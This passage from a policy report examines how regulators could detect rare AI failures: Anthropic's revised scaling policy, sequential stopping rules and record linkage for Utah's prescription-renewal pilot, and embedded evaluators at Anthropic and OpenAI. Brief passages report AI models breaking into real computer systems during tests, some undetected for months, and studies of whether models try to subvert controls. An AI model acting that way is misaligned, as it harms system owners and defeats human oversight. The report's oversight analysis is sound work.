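The threshold can also discourage honesty. If declaring that a model has reached it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, the developer has a reason to decide that it hasn't. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Its main reason was that less careful developers might take the lead if it alone slowed down. The new version dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable,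 and reclassified some of the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk.

Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They add that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought, because an escape clause let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. On balance, they prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would probably break. That is a fair judgment of one company, but it suggests to governments that voluntary thresholds are least dependable when they are hardest to keep, and that the new reports will help only to a limited extent while the company largely assesses itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April,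 keeps the risk reports and a section on external review.

Anthropic has since put off the first stage of training for its next leading model by six weeks, to January, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Such a wait would only postpone the same decision unless there were a plan for using the time. In 90 days, testers could run millions of automated checks and engineers could repair faults or strengthen defences, but they probably couldn't finish another long laboratory trial.

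### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of harm in mind. Supporters of adaptive regulation tend to discuss products such as lending software and diagnostic tools, which a regulator can withdraw, while their critics often discuss weapons and loss of control. Both can be right about their own examples. But one general-purpose model may help a clinic write letters and also help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, so officials can't always put the product in one category.

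They also disagree about whether a catastrophe would come with warnings. Suppose near misses happen *k* times as often as the catastrophe, officials hear about a share *r* of them, and the first report is enough to make them stop the system immediately. If the events occur at random, the chance that the catastrophe comes before any reported near miss is

1 / (1 + *kr*).

If there are 50 near misses for every catastrophe and all are reported, the chance that the first event officials hear about is a catastrophe is about 2%. If they hear about one near miss in ten, the chance is 17%, and if they hear about one in 100, it is 67%. People who expect plenty of warning are therefore assuming that near misses will be reported, as well as that the technology will produce many of them. Slow responses add to the risk, because a second event may follow before officials have acted on the first. In 2026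 AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, and some of the break-ins went unrecognised for months. Optimists can reply that the warnings did come, and that none of the incidents was a catastrophe.

The harm from delay is easier to investigate, but each side tends to assume the answer that suits it. Waiting three months for a treatment that saves lives does serious harm. The same wait for a slightly better chatbot may matter very little to users, although the developer could lose a great deal. When officials ask a company what would be lost through a delay, they should separate the public's loss from the company's.

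When the evidence is thin, the result can depend mostly on who has to prove their case. The manufacturer of a new medicine must show that it is safe enough before selling it, while for most software, a regulator has to find a problem before acting. If officials had to demonstrate the fault in the worked example before restricting the system, a trial of 1,250 uses would have a 1.2% chance of providing that proof if the fault existed. If the developer instead had to reduce a sceptical official's belief that the system was faulty from 10% to 1% by ordinary use alone, it would need 240,000 uses without a catastrophe. If the system was faulty, that trial would have about a 91% chance of causing one. A regulator that puts the burden on the developer would therefore have to accept other kinds of evidence, such as results from simulated attacks or proof that a separate safeguard would stop the failure.

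## Which designs would improve the chance of early detection?

Before a pilot starts, officials can decide how fast it may grow, how many errors will stop it and who will look for injured patients. These decisions can reduce the number of people a hidden fault harms before someone notices it, although they don't make a small trial any larger. Some cost very little.

### Limiting the next stage

Suppose a trial has *N* uses without a severe failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be about 3/*N*. If the next stage has *cN* uses, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as

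*cN* × 3/*N* = 3*c*.

A stage four times as large as the trial could therefore have about 12 failures, and one ten times as large could have about 30. These numbers are the same whether the trial had 250 patients or 250,000.

The worse each failure would be, the smaller *c* should be. If officials will accept a loss of at most *B* in the next stage, and each failure costs *s*, *c* should be no more than *B*/(3*s*). The table uses an invented limit of $3 million for *B* and assumes that every stage is clean.

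| Cost of one failure | Largest *c* | Next stage after 1,250 clean patients | Stages needed to reach 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (a hospital stay) | 10 | 12,500 | 2 |
| $250,000 (a lasting injury) | 4 | 5,000 | 3 |
| $10 million (a death) | 0.1 | 125 | 46 |

For deaths, the limit would stop almost all growth until officials had other evidence that the rate was low, such as results from prepared cases. The design's main drawback is that patients who would benefit have to wait.

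Utah's first expansion adds 1,000 patients to the initial 250, so its *c* is 4. The third phase covers all later patients with no upper limit, so its *c* is undefined. Officials should also count only the uses in which somebody would have recognised a failure. If physicians review 10% of the next 5,000 patients' renewals, *N* rises from 1,250 to 1,750, not to 6,250.

### Deciding when to stop

If Utah's officials ran an ordinary significance test at each monthly meeting with a company, they would stop too many sound pilot programs. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk only if they run it once, because each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. If they run it five times, at even intervals as results accumulate, the overall risk is about 14%, and with ten times it is about 19%.

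In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for inspecting military supplies that allows a look after every item. In his sequential probability ratio test, officials choose a tolerable failure rate, *p*₀, and an intolerable one, *p*₁. After *n* patients and *k* severe errors, they calculate

ratio = (*p*₁/*p*₀)ᵏ × [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The ratio measures how much more likely the results are under the intolerable rate than under the tolerable one. Officials stop the pilot if the ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α* and clear the product if the ratio falls to *β*/(1 − *α*). Here *α* is the chance of stopping a product with the tolerable rate, and *β* is the chance of clearing one with the intolerable rate. The pilot continues while the ratio stays between those limits.

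Suppose officials would tolerate one severe error per 1,000 patients but not five, and set *α* at 5% and *β* at 10%. They stop the pilot when the likelihood ratio reaches 18 and clear the product when it falls to about 0.105. Each severe error multiplies the ratio by 5, and each patient without one multiplies it by 0.996. Two errors among the first 50 patients give a ratio of about 21, so officials stop the pilot.

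| Severe errors so far | Stop if they all occur within the first | Clear the product if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 562 patients |
| 1 | – | 964 patients |
| 2 | 83 patients | 1,366 patients |
| 3 | 486 patients | 1,768 patients |
| 4 | 888 patients | 2,170 patients |
| 5 | 1,290 patients | 2,572 patients |

If the true rate is five in 1,000, this test reaches a decision after about 590 patients on average. A fixed-size test with the same risks of error would need about 1,340.

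Under this rule, a single error never stops the pilot. If officials instead stopped at the first severe error, 71% of pilots with 1,250 patients would stop even if severe errors occurred only at the tolerable rate. A reasonable compromise is to pause and investigate after any death the system might have caused, and to use the boundary for less serious errors.

The test also can't make up for a lack of patients. If the two rates being compared were one and five in 100,000, officials would need about 56,000 patients without a case of harm to clear the product.

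Wald's test has another weakness, which is that officials must pick a single intolerable rate. If they pick five times the tolerable rate and the true rate is only twice as high, the test will usually clear the product. American vaccine researchers therefore use a version called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate best fits the data. If they expect *E* cases by coincidence and observe a larger number, *O*, then

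log ratio = *O* × ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*).

They set the alarm level so that the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5%. If they plan to monitor until they would expect five coincidental cases, the level is about 3.3. If they would have expected two coincidental cases by now but have observed six, the log ratio is 2.6 and monitoring continues. A seventh case raises it to 3.8 and prompts an investigation. This version suits harms with a known background rate, such as serious bleeding among people on blood thinners.

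Utah's agreement with Doctronic contains neither kind of boundary. Adding one would require little more than a spreadsheet, but officials would have to state publicly how many severe errors they would tolerate.

### Comparison groups

Officials can't tell from a count of injuries how many would have happened without the AI. To find out, they could randomly assign applicants to renew through the AI or through a clinician, then compare injury rates between the two groups.

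For rare harms, a randomised trial requires far more people than any state pilot will have. If the AI doubles the rate of a harm from one to two in 10,000, a trial requires about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase. Randomising whole clinics is often easier, but it requires even more people because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With 500 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.001 between outcomes at the same clinic, the sample size must be multiplied by a design effect of 1 + 499 × 0.001, or about 1.5. Each group would then need about 350,000 patients at 700 clinics.

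Differences in common outcomes are much easier to detect. If 20% of patients normally run out of their medicine and the AI reduces this to 15%, a study with about 900 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Utah could therefore test its best argument, that easier renewals keep people on their medicines, with not many more patients than it planned for its first two phases. To detect a rise in hospital admissions from 2% to 2.5%, it would need about 14,000 patients in each group.

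In a staggered introduction, every region eventually gets the product, in random order. Suppose six regions start three months apart, and officials discover a severe fault just before the third is due to start. The four regions still waiting have avoided the harm, and analysts can use them to estimate what happens without the AI. Analysts have to allow for changes that affect every region, such as a bad flu season. The last region would wait 15 months for the product, and an online service would have to check where its patients live.

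None of Utah's benchmarks for Doctronic compares patients' health in either of these ways.

### Pooling small pilots

If twenty states each ran a pilot with 1,250 patients, pooling the results would give a sample of 25,000. If none of the pilots had a severe error, the upper bound on the error rate would fall from 0.24% to 0.012%, or about one in 8,300. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the pooled pilots would have a 92% chance of including at least one error, compared with 12% for a single pilot. Pooling also helps when the cause is unclear. A single unexplained bleed in each of five states may look like bad luck, but a reviewer who sees all five cases could notice that the patients took the same drug.

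The states would have to count the same things. If one counts patients and another counts renewals, or if they disagree about which errors are severe, the combined rate means little. Each incident record should include at least the drug, the software version, the information the AI had and what happened to the patient.

If all twenty pilots used the same model, pooling their results would still improve the estimate of how often that model fails with ordinary patients, but it would not reveal faults that every pilot misses for the same reason. In the earlier example, where each drug has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying a fault, twenty pilots that cover the same 30 drugs have the same 3% chance of including a faulty one as a single pilot. If they covered 600 different drugs, the chance would be 45%.

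If every pilot used the same model, lawmakers would also learn little about other companies' products. If one model in 50 had a serious fault, twenty pilots of a single model would have a 2% chance of including a faulty one, compared with 33% for pilots of twenty different models. One advantage of sharing a model is that a warning from one state applies to all the others.

The EU's AI Act takes a first step towards pooling by requiring a single information platform for sandboxes. *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), from the Italian research centre CybeRights Center, collects further proposals from academics, officials and companies. They include common documentation, exit reports that record failures and unresolved problems, and a European repository of results. Several contributors thought failures were especially valuable, and one wanted lawmakers to fix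 the procedure and expected outputs before each experiment began. Pooling would not resolve another contributor's objection that sandbox results should not be called "evidence", because sandboxes usually have no research question or hypothesis.

Shared tests would also help. Buscemi and colleagues point out that developers and regulators can choose from a growing number of tests but have no standard set. They outline open-source software that authorities in different countries could use to set up comparable tests.

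Confidentiality is the main obstacle to pooling incident records, since a company that fears exposure may not join a sandbox. But regulators can share these records without running joint tests, which the financial regulators who tried them found very difficult.

### Finding injured patients

Someone outside the company could link its list of renewals to hospital and death records, so that officials don't have to rely on the injuries the company hears about. If that raised the share of severe errors officials learn about from one in ten to eight in ten, the expected number of severe errors by the time of the third report would fall from 30 to about four.

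Linking records requires patients' consent or legal authority, and hospital data can arrive months late. Investigators would also find many illnesses unrelated to the AI. Even so, linking records is probably the most useful addition to a small medical pilot, because it covers patients who never contact the company again.

The State of Utah's slides list third-party validation of Doctronic's reported data and stronger requirements for electronic health records. Validation can show whether the company's figures are accurate, but not whether the company missed an injured patient. Bruce reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two large local health systems, have signed on to the state's AI programme. Their records could help identify missed injuries if the state arranged access.

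### Retesting after updates

Officials could require a company to run each new version on stored cases before patients use it, and have physicians review the decisions that changed. If many decisions changed, or the company added a new kind of drug, the pilot could return to full review for the affected cases.

Such a rule might delay an urgent repair, so it needs an exception that lets the company fix a dangerous fault first and complete the tests soon afterwards. The rule would also have to cover updates to models the company buys from others.

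Before signing an agreement, the Utah Office of AI Policy already asks for a demonstration or a test version of the product, which its staff can try to break. It prefers a test version for generative AI and for products that patients use directly. If companies kept the test version up to date, staff could try to break it again after every major change.

### Assessors inside the companies

Developers hold much of the evidence about the most capable models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the developer's monitors and procedures as on the model.

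In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the independent evaluator METR desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto findings. But it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides which material belongs in them.

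METR's first reports show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold, a judgment an outsider would have had little basis to make.

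Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, though. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors move faster. The concern is legitimate, but regulators who have only the public report must take much of it on trust.

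OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

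- Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part.
- OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can disclose whether they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The restriction on internal models matters most for early detection, because a fault is easiest to contain before release. The complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the terms don't provide for sending them to a regulator.

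Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone could detect such attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

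In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

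The programmes are voluntary and examine a few companies in depth rather than the whole market. They also depend on methods that researchers are still developing. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" may be premature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Assessors can still check whether a company searched its records or followed its own rules.

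An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Annual audits are slow for a fast-growing product, because a fault that arises at a random time would wait an average of six months for the next one. If use doubled every three months, use would quadruple during that wait. The law also won't reach small companies such as Doctronic. Audits would help more if they checked that a company searched its own records every week.

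### Safeguards that work without detection

Some protections limit the damage even if nobody knows a fault exists. The simplest is a cap on use. If a system makes a fatal error once in 1,000 prescriptions, a cap of 10,000 prescriptions a year limits expected deaths to ten a year. A cap gives less protection against a single catastrophe. If each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, there is still about a 10% chance that it happens within 10,000 uses.

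Human approval can stop errors that no trial has revealed. If a physician takes three minutes to check a renewal, checking 100,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time physicians. If only the riskiest drugs needed approval, and they made up 5% of renewals, checking them would take 250 hours. Approval offers less protection if physicians lack the full medical record or approve the AI's decisions out of habit, as some staff did in the AI Airlock study. Yet Utah is moving towards less human review, and Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without it.

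A fault that officials discover late does less harm if the deployment is easy to reverse. A company can keep the previous version ready, and clinics can keep enough staff to take over if the AI goes offline. Limiting renewals of a newly added drug to 30 days, instead of up to 90, would give someone an earlier chance to catch a mistake, but patients would need renewals more often and would be more likely to run out. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still withdraw it, though outside researchers then have less freedom to study it.

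Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm before anyone has measured it. Suppose each fatal error costs the company $10 million in damages. At one fatal error per 100,000 renewals, its expected cost is $100 per renewal. But if only one family in ten discovers the cause and wins its case, the expected cost falls to $10. Deterrence therefore depends partly on detection. Good records make harm easier to detect, which also strengthens deterrence.

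Utah asks applicants for an insurance or liability policy as part of its review. An insurer may demand better safeguards or charge more for a riskier drug list, although it has no better record of rare failures than the state does. Utah also caps fines and protects companies that follow the agreed rules from state enforcement. These terms may attract applicants, but they reduce the state's leverage. Liability is weaker still for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay damages far beyond its assets and insurance.

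People harmed by a sandboxed product may not have agreed to take part in the test. One contributor to the CybeRights Center report thinks they should be able to hold the state liable as well. State liability would give officials a stronger reason to set strict limits, though some might respond by approving fewer pilots.

### Utah's choices

Utah's AI office has asked the state medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals and four models for permanent regulation. Two of the models could include many of the designs described here. A "clinical trial framework" would rely on evidence from structured, monitored trials. "AI lifecycle management" would oversee a product for as long as it was in use, monitoring it for adverse outcomes, bias and changes in its performance. The third model would have AI work under a physician's oversight, and the fourth would have it earn a licence through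 a supervised "digital residency".

The trial framework is better suited to measuring benefits and common errors. Lifecycle oversight has a better chance of finding rare errors because it continues after the product has many users, but it exposes more people to an error before anyone finds it. Utah could combine the two by requiring a trial before a product is widely used and linked health records afterwards. The State of Utah's slides describe each approach in only a few words and don't specify sample sizes, stopping rules or what would trigger a retest.

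Utah has already begun using outside evaluators. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes pilots for prescription renewals, acne care and postpartum physical therapy. A common reporting format would make the pilots easier to supervise, but combining their results would not give a useful error rate, because a missed skin cancer and a bad exercise plan are different harms.

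If Utah approved all 40 proposals and gave each a stopping rule with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it could expect to stop about two acceptable products by chance. Officials would therefore need a procedure for investigating a stopped pilot and restarting it if the product turned out to be acceptable.
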